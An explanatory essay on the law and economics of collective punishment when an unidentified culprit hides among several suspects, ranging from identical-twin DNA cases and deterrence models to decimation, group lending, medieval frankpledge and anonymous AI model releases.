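# Punishing every plausible suspect to deter an unidentified culprit

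## What it means to punish every suspect

In collective punishment, an enforcer penalises every member of a group for something that one or some of them did. Armies, courts, governments and schoolteachers have used it since ancient times. The hardest cases to judge are those in which the culprit is certainly one of several people or organisations, but nobody can tell which.

A criminal case from Grand Rapids, Michigan, shows the problem with only two suspects. One night in November 1999, a man raped a 26-year-old art student who was walking to her car after an evening class. He attacked from behind, so she could not describe him. Detectives found no fingerprints or witnesses, and the DNA they recovered from him matched nobody in their databases. Five years later, a man in prison for another sexual offence gave a DNA sample with his parole application, and it matched, according to The New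 York Times (2019). But he had an identical twin, and the standard forensic test cannot tell identical twins apart. WOOD Radio's *Ruling stalls identical twins rape case* (2018) reported that both brothers had histories of sexual assault, both denied the attack and neither had an alibi.

Prosecutors charged neither man. They hoped to use a new test that searches the whole genome for the few mutations that only one twin carries. But in 2017 a judge in Boston excluded the test from a similar case because no other laboratory had replicated it, and the Michigan prosecutors dropped the idea.

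*Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023), a study of collective punishment by the law professor J. Shahar Dillbary and the economist Thomas Miceli, begins with these twins. In their analysis, the enforcer has to choose between punishing all, some or none of the suspects. Punishing both brothers would certainly punish the rapist, but also an innocent man. Tossing a coin to pick one would give an even chance of punishing the rapist or his innocent brother. Punishing neither would spare the innocent brother but leave the rapist free. With more suspects, the enforcer can also choose how many to punish. If he picks eight people at random out of ten, he has an 80% chance of including the culprit, but he punishes at least seven innocent people.

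American prosecutors have been inconsistent about charging every suspect. When a baby has injuries that only its mother or father can have inflicted, and nothing shows which, they often charge neither parent. In Illinois, a trial court convicted both twins in a pair over a shooting, but an appeal court reversed the convictions in 1979 because no witness could say which twin had fired. After windows were smashed during protests at the 2017 presidential inauguration, however, police in Washington arrested more than 200 people, and prosecutors tried to hold dozens of them responsible for damage that a handful had done. Juries mostly refused to convict, and by 2018 prosecutors had dropped all the remaining charges. Dillbary and Miceli still count the arrests and the months under indictment as a penalty, which seems right because those people suffered for someone else's act.

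The suspect group is the smallest set of actors certain to contain the culprit, and n is its size. Attribution is finding out who was responsible for an act, usually with some probability of error. In Grand Rapids, attribution narrowed the suspect group from most of the men in the area to n = 2, but no further.

The number of suspects, n, need not stay fixed. InsideNoVa's *Breakthrough in twin DNA analysis leads to historic conviction* reports that in August 2025 a Virginia jury convicted one of a pair of identical twins of a 1987 rape. The laboratory had searched for somatic mutations, which are changes in DNA that arise after conception. Forensic's *DNA Analysis Leads to Individual Twin in 1987 Rape Cold Case* describes the method. The Boston case also ended in a conviction, without the new test, after an accomplice who had known the brothers since high school named one of them as part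 of a plea deal. So n depends partly on how much the enforcer will spend and partly on whether someone who knows the culprit has a reason to name him.

### Four practices under one name

The phrase "collective punishment" covers several practices that work differently, and people often use evidence about one in arguments about another. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether everyone else would go free if someone proved who the culprit was.

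Where the enforcer punishes all the candidates only because he cannot identify the culprit, the answer is yes. *Collective Responsibility* (Miceli, 2013) gives two old examples. Under the Code of Hammurabi, a robbery victim who could not identify the robber could claim compensation from the city where the robbery happened. Old English law required village residents to raise a "hue and cry" after a robbery and made them pay for the loss if they failed to identify the robber. The twins case involves the same practice, and the main questions are whether it can be effective and whether it can be just. Three other practices provide evidence about it, but each differs from it in a way that limits how far that evidence applies.

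Sometimes a group answers for a member whose identity is known. When a delivery driver injures a pedestrian, the employer pays, even if the driver's guilt is clearly established. In Roman law the head of a household had to pay for wrongs done by his sons or slaves, or else hand over the wrongdoer. The usual reasons for such rules are that the worker or the son cannot afford the damages and that the employer or the father can control him. These rules are a good place to look for evidence on whether people with power over an offender will use it. They are a poorer guide to a group of strangers or rivals, who may lack, as the twins did, the power an employer has to dismiss a careless driver.

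A sector-wide sanction is a trade or financial restriction on a whole industry or country rather than on named offenders. Governments that impose one often know whom they object to, such as a regime that shelters terrorists, and keep the restriction in place for that reason. Its effects on everyone else still show how much a broad penalty harms the innocent, and whether the people who suffer it turn against the guilty party or rally around it.

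Roman commanders practised decimation, the execution of one soldier in ten, chosen at random, and the Italian army did something similar in the First World War to companies that fled. Miceli points out that all the men in these cases were in a sense equally responsible, and that the army drew lots because shooting everybody would have lost it too many men. Decimation therefore involves no hidden culprit, but it can illustrate how people respond to a small chance of a terrible penalty. If an enforcer drew one person by lot from n suspects, only one of whom was guilty, he would punish the culprit only once in n times on average.

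Real cases do not always fit these distinctions. An occupying army that burns a village because an unknown resident shot a soldier is punishing every suspect, which the law of war forbids. If the army also believes that the villagers are hiding the gunman, it is partly punishing them for something they did themselves. Miceli observes that modern societies tend to tolerate group penalties when the other members seem at least partly to blame. So when an example seems to justify collective punishment, it is important to ask whether the "innocent" members really were innocent.

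### The standard model of deterrence

One reason to punish both twins is retribution, since it is the only way to be sure that the rapist suffers for what he did. Another is deterrence, which economists have developed further than any other reason, starting from a model that Gary Becker published in 1968.

Let g be the gain that an actor expects from an offence, F the penalty, and p the probability that he will suffer it. In Becker's model he offends if

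g > p × F.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. If rioting carries ten years in prison and a rioter has a 90% chance of conviction, his expected sentence is nine years, and he riots only if rioting is worth more to him than avoiding that sentence. To reduce crime, an enforcer can raise p, by paying for more police and better laboratories, or raise F.

Failed attribution weakens deterrence by lowering p, the probability that an offender is punished. Suppose that an offence would bring a firm a gain of 10, that the fine is 50, and that the firm has a 30% chance of having to pay it. The expected penalty is 15, which exceeds the gain, so the firm is deterred. If half of the investigations that would have succeeded instead end with several equally plausible suspects and no penalty for anyone, the probability falls to 15% and the expected penalty to 7.5, which is less than the gain. The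 enforcer could restore deterrence by raising the fine above 67, but only if the firm could pay that much and the courts would accept it. No fine is large enough if the firm knows that investigators will always be left with two equally plausible suspects (n = 2) and punish neither, because p is then zero and so is the expected penalty.

The condition "if the actor knows" matters because deterrence depends on what the culprit expects beforehand. There is no sign that the Grand Rapids rapist expected his twin to confuse a DNA test. The model suits offenders who can plan their anonymity, and it probably fits a company or a state better than it fits a man committing a violent crime at night.

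Punishing the whole suspect group raises p, the probability that the culprit is punished, without solving the case. The culprit is in the group by definition, so a penalty on every member reaches him, and his expected penalty no longer depends on whether anyone can identify him within the group. In a formal comparison, how this fares against searching for the individual depends on the cost of the search and on how much society objects to punishing innocent people.

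Becker's model leaves that last consideration out because it assumes that only the guilty are punished. Dillbary and Miceli point out that the leftover probability, 1 − p, is ambiguous. Suppose an unknown person has smashed a shop window and p is 90%. In the remaining 10% of cases, either nobody is punished or somebody innocent is. The window-breaker has no reason to care which, but the difference is large for everyone else. It is the reason for counting a wrongful-punishment cost, the loss to society when a penalty falls on someone innocent. Miceli writes k for this cost per person. If a group of n suspects contains one culprit, punishing all of them creates a total wrongful-punishment cost of (n − 1) × k, which is k for the twins and 199k for a crowd of 200.

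Two old maxims, which Dillbary and Miceli compare, give some idea of the range of possible values for k. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A saying attributed to Otto von Bismarck holds that it is better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one guilty person to escape. Neither was probably meant literally, but if taken that way, Bismarck's rule would allow an enforcer to punish any suspect group of up to eleven, since ten innocent people would then suffer for one guilty. Blackstone's would never allow it, because even a group of two has one innocent person for each guilty one. Much of the disagreement about collective punishment is about the size of k, which no experiment can settle.

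The people with the power to punish may not use an honest figure either. Dillbary and Miceli argue that enforcers routinely discount or ignore the cost to the innocent, especially when the group is an unpopular minority. They cite the police in Oneonta, New York, who stopped Black people throughout the town after an attack by one allegedly Black assailant. An enforcer who sets k at zero for people he dislikes has no reason to keep n small.

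Collective punishment can also weaken deterrence. An actor's restraint should depend on his marginal penalty, which is how much more punishment he expects if he offends than if he does not. In Becker's model an actor who behaves well expects no punishment, so the marginal penalty is p × F. Under collective punishment he may be punished for someone else's offence. If he thinks there is a 40% chance that another member will trigger the group's penalty anyway, and a second offence would add nothing to it, then good behaviour can spare him the penalty only in the other 60% of cases. Dillbary and Miceli mention this effect but set it aside as too remote to influence most people. That is reasonable for ordinary citizens, who seldom find themselves in a suspect group, but much less so for one of five firms in the same risky business.

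### An unknown culprit among AI developers

AI developers can easily plan to release a model anonymously. In March 2026 a powerful model called Hunter Alpha appeared on a platform for software developers without its maker's name. The popular guess was DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, but Baptista (2026) reported in *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* that the maker was Xiaomi, which is better known for phones and electric cars. The model harmed nobody, but if it had been dangerous, a regulator acting on the popular guess would have punished the wrong company. Punishing every company on a short list of suspects might have missed Xiaomi too. The group punished has to be certain to include the culprit, and a list of the most likely suspects may leave the culprit out.

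In August the company Z.AI said it had built another anonymous model, Ox Alpha, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha*. Developers have good reason to come forward when their product is popular. If an anonymous model had helped someone carry out an attack, its developer would probably keep quiet, and its competitors would remain under suspicion too.

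### Four positions

People take roughly four positions on such cases. Some rely on direct deterrence, in which the would-be culprit is deterred by the penalty he himself expects. They want to punish the whole group so that he gains nothing by hiding in it. Others rely on self-policing, in which members of a threatened group watch, restrain or report one another to avoid the shared penalty. Members may do this, and they often know things that no investigator could find out. Opponents object that punishing a person for what somebody else did wrongs him, however much crime it prevents. Supporters of limited liability propose a compromise based on group liability, a legal duty on each member of a group to pay for harm that another member may have caused. They would cap the amount and add a right of exculpation, so that anyone who can show that he did not cause the harm escapes the penalty.

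## The case that the hidden culprit is hit for certain

Supporters of direct deterrence want to fine every suspect because punishing nobody lets a well-hidden culprit escape. Fining the whole group ensures that he pays, and he gains nothing by throwing suspicion on a rival. The authorities also spend nothing on finding out who did it.

Supporters can also partly answer the objection that this policy punishes innocent people. The group is punished only if the offence happens, so if the threat deters the would-be culprit, nobody is punished. Someone can therefore care a good deal about wrongful punishment and still want to threaten the whole group, provided the threat is believable.

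But comparing collective punishment only with doing nothing makes it look better than it should. The enforcer could instead pick one suspect at random and fine him more heavily, or pay for an investigation and fine whoever looks guiltiest. Miceli and his fellow economist Kathleen Segerson compared all of these policies in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (2004), and their results are less favorable to the simple argument.

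### Fining everyone or fining one suspect at random

In the model, one member of a group of n people has a chance to commit an offence, and the others have nothing to gain from it. He is risk neutral, meaning he cares only about how much he would pay on average. The enforcer announces a policy beforehand and keeps to it. Detection costs c, which rises with the accuracy of the investigation and the number of suspects. Every dollar an innocent person pays costs society σ (sigma), so the cost of wrongly punishing one person, k, is σ times the fine.

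Suppose there are five suspects and the enforcer wants the culprit to expect a penalty of 10. He can fine all five suspects 10 each, or he can fine one of them, chosen at random, 50. The random fine gives the culprit a one-in-five chance of paying 50, which is the same expected penalty. In general, with n suspects, a fine of F on every suspect deters as much as a fine of n × F on one chosen at random.

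The innocent also lose the same amount under both policies. When everyone pays 10, the four innocent people pay 40 in total. When one random person pays 50, that person is innocent four times in five, so innocent people again pay 40 on average. Since neither policy requires spending on detection, Miceli and Segerson conclude that they are equally good. Hitting the culprit for certain has no special deterrent value, because a larger fine makes up for a smaller chance of paying it.

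Suppose that the enforcer can pay for an investigation that picks the right person half the time, compared with one time in five when drawing names. A fine of 20 is then enough, since half of 20 is 10. The culprit expects the same penalty as before, but innocent people together pay 10 on average, because half the time one of them pays 20. For each offence that still happens, the investigation saves the innocent 30. If that saving is worth more to society than the investigation costs, individual punishment is better than punishing everyone. If it is worth less, the enforcer can draw names instead, which costs nothing and does just as well as punishing everyone. So when deterrence is the goal, individual punishment never does worse than collective punishment, and it does better whenever an investigation is worth more than it costs.

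Punishing others alongside the culprit does not add deterrence in this model, because he is the only person who needs deterring and he does not care how many others are punished with him. Most people would probably guess the opposite, since collective punishment puts more people at risk of a penalty.

The investigation is also more useful here than in Becker's model. Becker's reasoning implies that an enforcer should save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. In the example, the enforcer could halve the accuracy of the investigation to 25% and double the fine to 40, and the culprit would still expect to pay 10. But innocent people would pay 30 on average instead of 10. An enforcer who cares about them therefore has a reason to pay for good evidence even when he could deter the culprit more cheaply.

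These results do not account for the chance that other members will turn the culprit in, which is a separate reason to threaten a group. The culprit might also turn himself in if the enforcer offered him a lower penalty, but this would work equally well under either policy, since he expects a penalty of 10 in both cases and would accept anything less.

### Why retribution can favour punishing everyone

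Miceli and Segerson then change the enforcer's goal. The crime has already happened, and he wants the culprit to suffer a penalty that fits it. They write B(F) for the social benefit of imposing a fine F on the true offender. This benefit rises until the fine fits the crime and falls after that, because too harsh a penalty is also unjust. If p is now the probability that an investigation picks the right person, the net benefits are:

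Fining everyone: B(F) − (n − 1)σF

Fining one suspect: pB(F) − (1 − p)σF − c

Fining everyone secures all of B(F) but makes n − 1 innocent people pay. Fining only one suspect limits that number to at most one, but secures B(F) only some of the time.

A retributive enforcer who misses the culprit four times out of five cannot make up for it by fining him five times as much when he is hit, because a fine that large would be out of proportion to the crime. Random fines therefore lose the advantage they had when the goal was deterrence. If fining one random suspect does more good than harm, fining all n suspects the same amount each does n times as much net good.

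An invented example shows how accurate an investigation must be to beat punishing everyone. Suppose B(F) = 20F − F², so the fitting fine is 10 and imposing it on the culprit yields a benefit of 100. Let σ be 1 and let there be five suspects. The best fine on everyone is then 8, which gives a net benefit of 64. If only one random suspect is fined, the best fine is also 8, but the net benefit is only 12.8, a fifth as much. An investigation that is right 80% of the time yields about 78 before its own cost, so it is better than punishing everyone if it costs less than 14. If it is right only 60% of the time, it yields about 56, and punishing everyone is better even if the investigation is free. A free investigation breaks even with punishing everyone when it is right slightly more than two-thirds of the time.

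The enforcer in this example charges 8 when he thinks 10 would fit the crime, because he must also charge four innocent people every extra dollar he charges the culprit. With ten suspects the best fine falls to 5.5, and with 21 or more it falls to zero. So a culprit facing this kind of enforcer is certain to pay whatever fine is set, but he can still gain from hiding among more people because the fine will be lower.

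Judges may make a similar adjustment when they doubt a defendant's guilt. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, found that American defendants whom courts later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicted defendants. Among the wrongly convicted, sentences were heavier where the evidence had looked stronger. One would expect this pattern if judges convict in doubtful cases but reduce the sentence.

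Retributive punishment also deters, even though that is not its purpose. In the example, the culprit expects to pay 8 if the enforcer fines everyone, 1.6 if he fines one random suspect, and 7.9 if he relies on an investigation that is right 80% of the time. Collective punishment therefore deters much more than fining a random suspect, but only about as much as the investigation, and a slightly more accurate investigation would deter more.

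Miceli and Segerson think this explains why collective punishment was so common in ancient societies, where people saw punishment as revenge and had no police to find the offender. Their examples fit the model, though they chose them to illustrate it, not to test it. In one example, from the Gospel of Matthew, King Herod first sends the wise men to find the infant Jesus and, when that fails, orders the killing of all the young children around Bethlehem. Herod put no value on innocent lives and had no means of detection, so the model would predict his choice, even though the killings missed Jesus.

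In Miceli's later, simpler version of the model, if wrongful punishment costs society nothing, punishing everyone beats punishing one suspect however good the detection is, whether the goal is revenge or deterrence. This differs from the earlier result about deterrence because he holds the penalty per person fixed. If the enforcer cannot raise the fine on a single suspect, he cannot make up for the times when he picks the wrong one, and punishing more people is the only free way to raise the culprit's expected penalty. The case for collective punishment as a deterrent therefore depends heavily on whether there is a limit to what one person can pay.

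### When nobody can pay the larger fine

Fines usually have a limit. Fining one of five suspects 50 works only if each of them has 50 and the law allows a fine that large. Dillbary and Miceli add a cap on fines to the model and let the enforcer choose how many suspects to punish.

Suppose again that there are five suspects and that the culprit must expect a penalty of 10, but that the highest fine anyone can afford is 20. Fining one random suspect 20 gives the culprit an expected penalty of only 4. Fining two gives 8, which is still too low. Fining three gives 12, so the enforcer has to fine at least three. If m is the number of people he fines, the rule is:

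m ≥ (n × required expected penalty) / (highest affordable fine)

Here that is 5 × 10 / 20 = 2.5, which he must round up because he cannot fine half a person.

Dillbary and Miceli give the example of a crowd of 200 protesters, one of whom has broken a window worth $500. The police could fine all of them $500, 50 random protesters $2,000 each, or one random protester $100,000. Each policy gives the window-breaker an expected fine of $500. But few protesters have $100,000, and if the poorest can pay only $2,000, the police have to fine at least 50 people to keep the expected fine at $500.

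If the cap is lower than the required expected penalty, no policy deters enough. Suppose the poorest protester can pay only $400 and the police fine everyone that amount. The window-breaker then pays $400 for certain, which is less than the damage he did. Better detective work would not help, because he already pays the maximum.

Fining three of the five suspects instead of all five means that fewer innocent people pay, 2.4 on average instead of four, but each pays more. If the enforcer trims the three fines to 16.67, so that the culprit expects to pay exactly 10, innocent people lose an average of 40 in total, the same as when all five pay 10. The two policies are therefore equally bad if the money is the only harm of wrongful punishment, but punishing three is better if much of the harm comes from the conviction itself.

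The cap therefore gives collective punishment a role in deterrence that it did not have when fines were unlimited. Detection is still useful, though, because an investigation that picks the right suspect half the time would let the enforcer fine one person 20 and punish no one else.

Evidence that only narrows the list of suspects is also useful. In another of Dillbary and Miceli's examples, police investigating the window have narrowed the 200 protesters to 50 suspects, with a 50% chance that the culprit is among them. Each suspect spends a day in jail, which costs him the equivalent of $500 and the state $100. The 50 jail terms cost $30,000 in total, and the culprit expects to lose $250. For the same total cost, the police could instead jail the 25 most likely suspects for two days each. Because the less likely suspects are dropped, the chance that the culprit is still in the group falls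 by less than half, while his sentence doubles. His expected penalty therefore rises. Alternatively, the police can keep it at $250 and spend less on investigating. They should keep shrinking the group and raising the sentence until one suspect is left or the sentence reaches the legal maximum.

The lower the maximum penalty, therefore, the more people an enforcer focused on deterrence will want to punish. Low maximum fines protect whoever is convicted from a ruinous fine, but they also give the authorities a reason to spread smaller fines over more innocent people. Dillbary and Miceli say they are explaining this logic, not recommending it.

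They think many enforcers ignore the cost to the innocent. Such an enforcer has no reason to investigate if the fine on each suspect can be as large as the harm, because he can get all the deterrence he wants by fining people at random or fining everyone. Their main example is police checkpoints, which delay every driver to catch a few. The US Supreme Court has approved such stops on the ground that each one is a trivial burden, even though about 99% of the people affected are innocent. A short delay may be trivial, but the same reasoning would justify a much heavier penalty if the people imposing it persuaded themselves that it was trivial too.

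### When other suspects might offend as well

So far, the assumption has been that only one member of the group could have committed the offence. This fairly describes a group of suspects after a crime, but deterrence has to work before the crime, when several of them may be thinking about committing one. For example, in an industry where any firm might cut corners, each firm has to consider what the others will do.

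In *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (2004), Henrik Lando, a professor of law and economics, disputed economists' long-held assumption that wrongful punishment reduces the marginal penalty for offending by making innocence less rewarding. He agreed that it does so when courts punish people for acts that never took place, such as when a faulty camera records a careful driver as speeding. But he argued that it does not when a court convicts the wrong person for a real crime. A man runs the risk of being wrongly convicted of somebody else's robbery whether or not he robs a bank himself, so that risk should not affect his decision.

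Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, replied that Lando had overlooked the criminal who goes free when someone else is convicted of his crime. Suppose an offender has a 50% chance of a $50 fine, so he expects to pay $25. If courts start fining the wrong person 10% of the time, they also let more offenders go. The offender's chance of a correct conviction might fall to 40%, which lowers the expected fine for his own crime to $20.

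Experiments give some support to the view that wrongful punishment weakens deterrence. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) had participants decide whether to steal from one another under different rates of wrongful punishment and wrongful acquittal. Sarel counts their results as evidence for this view.

Garoupa and Rizzolli's objection does not apply to a penalty on the whole group, which always punishes the guilty party. Lando's argument holds if each incident brings a new fine for every member. A firm that commits an offence then pays one more fine than it otherwise would, however many it already pays for other firms' offences.

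That bill can still be large. Suppose each firm has a 10% chance of committing an offence, and every firm is fined 10 for each offence in the group. In a group of five, a firm that commits no offence can expect to pay 4 for the others. In a group of twenty, it can expect to pay 19, nearly twice the fine for a single offence. It might reasonably decide to leave the industry, and careful firms would have the most reason to leave if they also earned the least from cutting corners. Miceli and Segerson's model leaves out this possibility because it treats the size of the group as fixed.

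Some penalties can happen only once. A government can shut down an industry or ban its product, but it cannot do so again for the second offence. None of these economists calculates the marginal penalty for that case, but it takes only a line of arithmetic. Let q be the probability that each other member offends, and suppose that they decide independently. The chance that none of them offends is (1 − q)^(n − 1). Only in that case does a member's good behaviour save it from the penalty, so its marginal penalty is:

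F × (1 − q)^(n − 1)

With a penalty of 10, this gives:

| Chance that each other member offends | 2 suspects | 5 suspects | 20 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 8.1 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

In a group of twenty firms, if each of the others has a 10% chance of offending, a firm that behaves well has only about a 14% chance of escaping the shutdown. So it will offend for any gain above 1.4, even though the shutdown would cost it 10. The formula does not apply if every incident brings a fresh penalty, and it would overstate the problem if the authorities could add a further penalty for a second offence, such as a longer ban.

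The members' expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose every firm would gain 5 from offending. If each trusts the others completely, its marginal penalty is the full 10 and they all behave. If each expects the others to offend, its marginal penalty is zero and they all offend. With five firms, offending becomes worthwhile once each thinks that every rival has more than about a 16% chance of offending. With twenty firms, the threshold is less than 4%. So a single shared penalty can work very well in a small group whose members trust one another, and hardly at all in a large group whose members do not. Lando mentions that wrongful punishment could produce such beliefs, though he treats this as a theoretical curiosity.

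Lando gives more attention to a related problem, which arises when several people could take the same opportunity. A known mugger who lets a victim pass may expect someone else to mug that victim, and may then fall under suspicion anyway. Lando thinks this rarely matters. With ten other suspects, a 50% chance that someone else commits the crime and a 10% chance that the court convicts the wrong person, the mugger who holds back has only a 0.5% chance of being wrongly convicted.

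Under collective punishment, a mugger who passes up a victim would still face a 50% risk of being fined, because every suspect pays whenever anyone commits the crime. If the fine is 10, he expects to pay 10 if he robs the victim and 5 if he doesn't, so his marginal penalty is only 5. This is true even if every crime brings a new fine, since there is only one victim to rob. Firms racing for the same prize are in much the same position. Each may reason that if it doesn't take the risk, a rival will, and it will then be penalized without having had a chance at the prize.

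A shared penalty may also carry less shame. The paper *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* points out that a criminal record means less when many of the people who have one are innocent. If all five suspects have the same conviction, an employer or customer who sees it can infer only a one-in-five chance of guilt. Someone who cares more about his reputation than his money may therefore lose less from certain conviction alongside the others than from a chance of being convicted alone.

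### Punishment by lot

In the model, a fine on everyone is equivalent to a larger fine on one random suspect, so anyone who accepts the first because it deters needs another reason to reject the second. Fining all five suspects 10 takes as much money from innocent people, on average, as fining one random suspect 50. Dillbary and Miceli write that punishment by lottery is no way to run criminal justice, and most people would agree, but the lottery only makes the arbitrariness easier to see.

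One practical reason enforcers sometimes draw lots is that some penalties cannot be divided. A commander can fine each of ten soldiers a tenth of a large sum, but he can only spread one execution among them by giving each a 10% chance of being killed. According to *Decimation*, an article on the ancient history site Livius, after the draw in a Roman decimation the nine survivors had to club the tenth man to death.

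Another reason not to punish everyone is that each extra punishment may burden the punisher more than the last, as when an army needs its soldiers or a prison is filling up. Miceli shows that punishing one random person can then be better than punishing everyone, even when the goal is retribution. War may be an exception, because Miceli and Segerson suggest that the attacker's burden per person punished can fall as the target grows, which would make it more tempting to punish a whole country.

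Which punishment deters more also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Most of the model's results assume that a certain loss of 10 and a one-in-five chance of losing 50 are the same to him. The gamble deters him more if he is cautious, while the certain fine deters him more if he enjoys risk, as some economists suppose criminals do. Eric Rasmusen found a related effect in work teams in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (1987). When an employer can see only the team's total output, one way to make cautious workers try harder is what he called a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them if output is low.

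Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, explained decimation in similar terms. The popular history site All That's Interesting quotes him as writing that "the danger and dread of drawing the fatal lot affect all equally". He added that the survivors had to eat barley rations, a public disgrace. The Roman penalty, as he described it, combined a small chance of death with a mild punishment that was certain for everyone who survived.

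In *Ab urbe condita*, his history of Rome, Livy describes a consul who tried to separate degrees of guilt among his soldiers after his army fled. The consul asked the men one by one where their weapons and standards were. He ordered the beheading of soldiers who had thrown away their arms, standard-bearers who had lost their standards and centurions who had deserted. Evidence against the rest was harder to get, so he drew lots among them and executed every tenth man.

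This may not have happened often. Michael Taylor argues in *Decimatio* (2022) that Roman commanders may have used the punishment a couple of times in the fifth and fourth centuries BC and then abandoned it. For generations afterwards, it survived mainly as a topic of conversation among aristocrats. Warlords of the late Republic, who had read about it and had nobody to restrain them, then brought it back.

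## The case that a threatened group polices itself

In the economists' models of direct deterrence, the innocent members of a group have no role. Supporters of self-policing think these models omit the best reason for threatening a group, which is that its members may be able to stop the culprit, or name him afterwards, with much less effort than the police would need.

Daryl Levinson, a law professor, made this argument in "Collective Sanctions" (2003). He held that an enforcer may punish members of a group without thinking them guilty, because they are "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals" (quoted in Liptak, *Is the group responsible for the individual's crime?*), and the threat gives them a reason to do so. In one of Liptak's examples, the Pakistani army told tribal elders near the Afghan border to hand over 72 men wanted for sheltering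 members of al-Qaeda, or soldiers would demolish houses in their town. The army knew whom it wanted but expected the elders to be better at finding them.

Levinson also doubts that the people who bear such penalties are always innocent. Defenders of his view see little difference between committing a crime and failing to stop or report one. This argument applies only to members who knew, or could have found out, what the culprit was doing.

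In small, crowded communities, most people probably did know who the culprit was. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, argued in 1980 that early societies relied on collective liability partly because they had so little privacy. People lived without separate rooms or doors, and everyone knew everyone else's business. Threatening an offender's whole kin group turned the population into informers and policemen. Dillbary and Miceli trace the modern literature on collective liability to this observation. Posner's argument applies much less well to the 200 people police arrested in Washington in 2017, because a protester might have seen somebody break a window without knowing who he was.

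Members also need some power over the offender. Becker (2006), in *On Collective Punishment*, a published exchange with Posner, objected to penalties on people who cannot prevent the harm. If the host of a large cocktail party had to pay for accidents drunken guests caused on the way home, he could hardly keep count of everyone's drinks, and the penalty would mainly discourage parties. A bar can count drinks more easily, but if bars had to pay for accidents by anyone they had served more than four drinks, heavy drinkers could have four in each of several bars.

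Becker accepted that parents should often pay for harm done by young children, whom they can control, and less often as the children grow up. He was more sceptical of old laws that made children pay their dead parents' debts, because children can rarely stop their parents from borrowing. Such a law might still restrain a parent who loved his children, but that would be direct deterrence, because it would depend on the parent's feelings, not on anything the children did.

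### Stopping the act or naming the culprit

Members of a threatened group can police it by stopping an offence beforehand or exposing the culprit afterwards. To stop an offence, they must know about it in advance and have some influence over the offender, whereas to expose him they need only know who he is and have a reason to say so.

Unlike witnesses to a stranger's crime, who can only report him, pupils in a school class can often both identify a culprit and restrain him. Posner thought a teacher who could not tell who had thrown a spitball could reasonably keep everyone in after school, because the pupils know who it was, can discourage him next time and lose very little by staying late.

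Group lending relies on prevention, which starts before the group forms. Banks in poor countries often cannot tell which villagers will repay a loan, but the villagers' neighbours can. The Grameen Bank became famous for letting villagers form small groups in which each borrower guaranteed the others' loans. The economist Hal Varian used this example to show how a lender can get borrowers to monitor one another. As Dillbary and Miceli point out, the villagers choose their own partners, so they can refuse anyone they distrust. The members of a suspect group usually have no such choice, and the twins in Grand Rapids had none.

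### When watching is worth the cost

A simple condition shows when a member will keep watch. Let Δ (delta) be the amount by which his watching lowers the chance of an incident, F the penalty he would pay if one happened, and w the cost of watching, including any bad feeling it causes. If he cares only about the average outcome, he watches if

Δ × F > w.

Suppose a member can lower the chance of an incident from 5% to 3% by watching, which costs him 1. If he would have to pay 100 after an incident, the reduction is worth 2 to him, so he watches. If ten members would split the 100, his share would be 10 and the reduction would be worth only 0.2, so he doesn't watch.

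Watching is still worth 2 to the ten members together, which is more than it costs. A well-organised group could collect 0.1 from each member and pay somebody to watch. Ten strangers, or ten competitors who keep secrets from one another, would find that much harder to arrange.

The enforcer can instead charge every member the full 100. Levmore (1995), in *Gomorrah to Ybarra and More*, calls charging members more than an equal share "overextraction." In the example, the group pays 1,000 for an incident that did 100 of harm, and 900 of that comes from innocent people. This would be absurd as compensation, but it makes sense as an incentive because each member now considers the whole harm he could help prevent, instead of only the tenth he would consider under an equal share.

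Charging even more would be a mistake. If each member had to pay 500, the two-point fall would be worth 10 to him, so he might spend 9 on watching his neighbours even though that would save society only 2 on average.

The law professors Cooter and Porat propose a similar rule for cases in which the authorities can measure the total harm but not each person's contribution. Every participant would pay for all of the "excessive harm", the amount by which the total exceeds the best achievable level. Suppose ten factories share a river, the best achievable total is 100 tonnes of waste, and inspectors measure 110. Each factory then pays for ten tonnes. If the total stays at 100, nobody pays. A factory that releases one more tonne pays for one more, just as it would if the inspectors could measure its waste separately. A single violent crime has no tolerable level to subtract, so the same rule would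 charge every suspect for all of it.

Even a full penalty on each member may not produce enough watching. One member's efforts might bring the risk down to 3%, and a second watcher might bring it only to 2.5%. That would reduce the second watcher's expected penalty by 0.5, which is not enough to justify his effort. Since nobody has reason to join the first watcher, each member may hope that somebody else will volunteer.

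The problem is worse if the penalty can fall only once. Suppose a regulator would close all ten firms in an industry after a single incident, at a cost of 100 to each. A careful firm can lower one rival's risk by two percentage points by watching it, but each of the other eight firms still has a 10% chance of causing an incident. The chance that none of the eight does is only 43%. Watching the rival therefore lowers the chance of closure by just 0.86 of a percentage point, which is worth 0.86 to the careful firm, so it will not watch if doing so costs more than that.

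In *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, Hamdani and Klement (2008) raise a related concern about companies. A criminal conviction can destroy a firm even when the court's own penalty is modest, because the firm may lose its licences, government contracts and reputation. They argue that such severe penalties are likely to fail in decentralised organisations where individual wrongdoers are hard to identify. These are also the organisations where an enforcer most needs employees to watch one another.

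Promising to release the group as soon as somebody proves who did it can also weaken prevention. Suppose a member thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will. His expected penalty from an incident is then 20, so reducing the risk of one by two percentage points is worth only 0.4 to him, and he stops watching. The culprit now faces an 80% chance that someone will prove his guilt, which may deter him if he would be punished more heavily alone. If he is reckless or does not expect to be caught, the enforcer has given up prevention for information that arrives only after the incident.

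### Tithings, hundreds and merchants

Medieval England had no professional police and relied on group penalties to catch criminals. Under frankpledge, men belonged to groups called tithings, often of ten men, though some were much larger. If a member committed a crime and escaped, his tithing had to pay. In the twelfth century the usual amount was half a mark (80 pence), or eight pence each for a tithing of ten. This was a heavy burden, and in some cases the sheriff seems to have waited a year or more to collect it.

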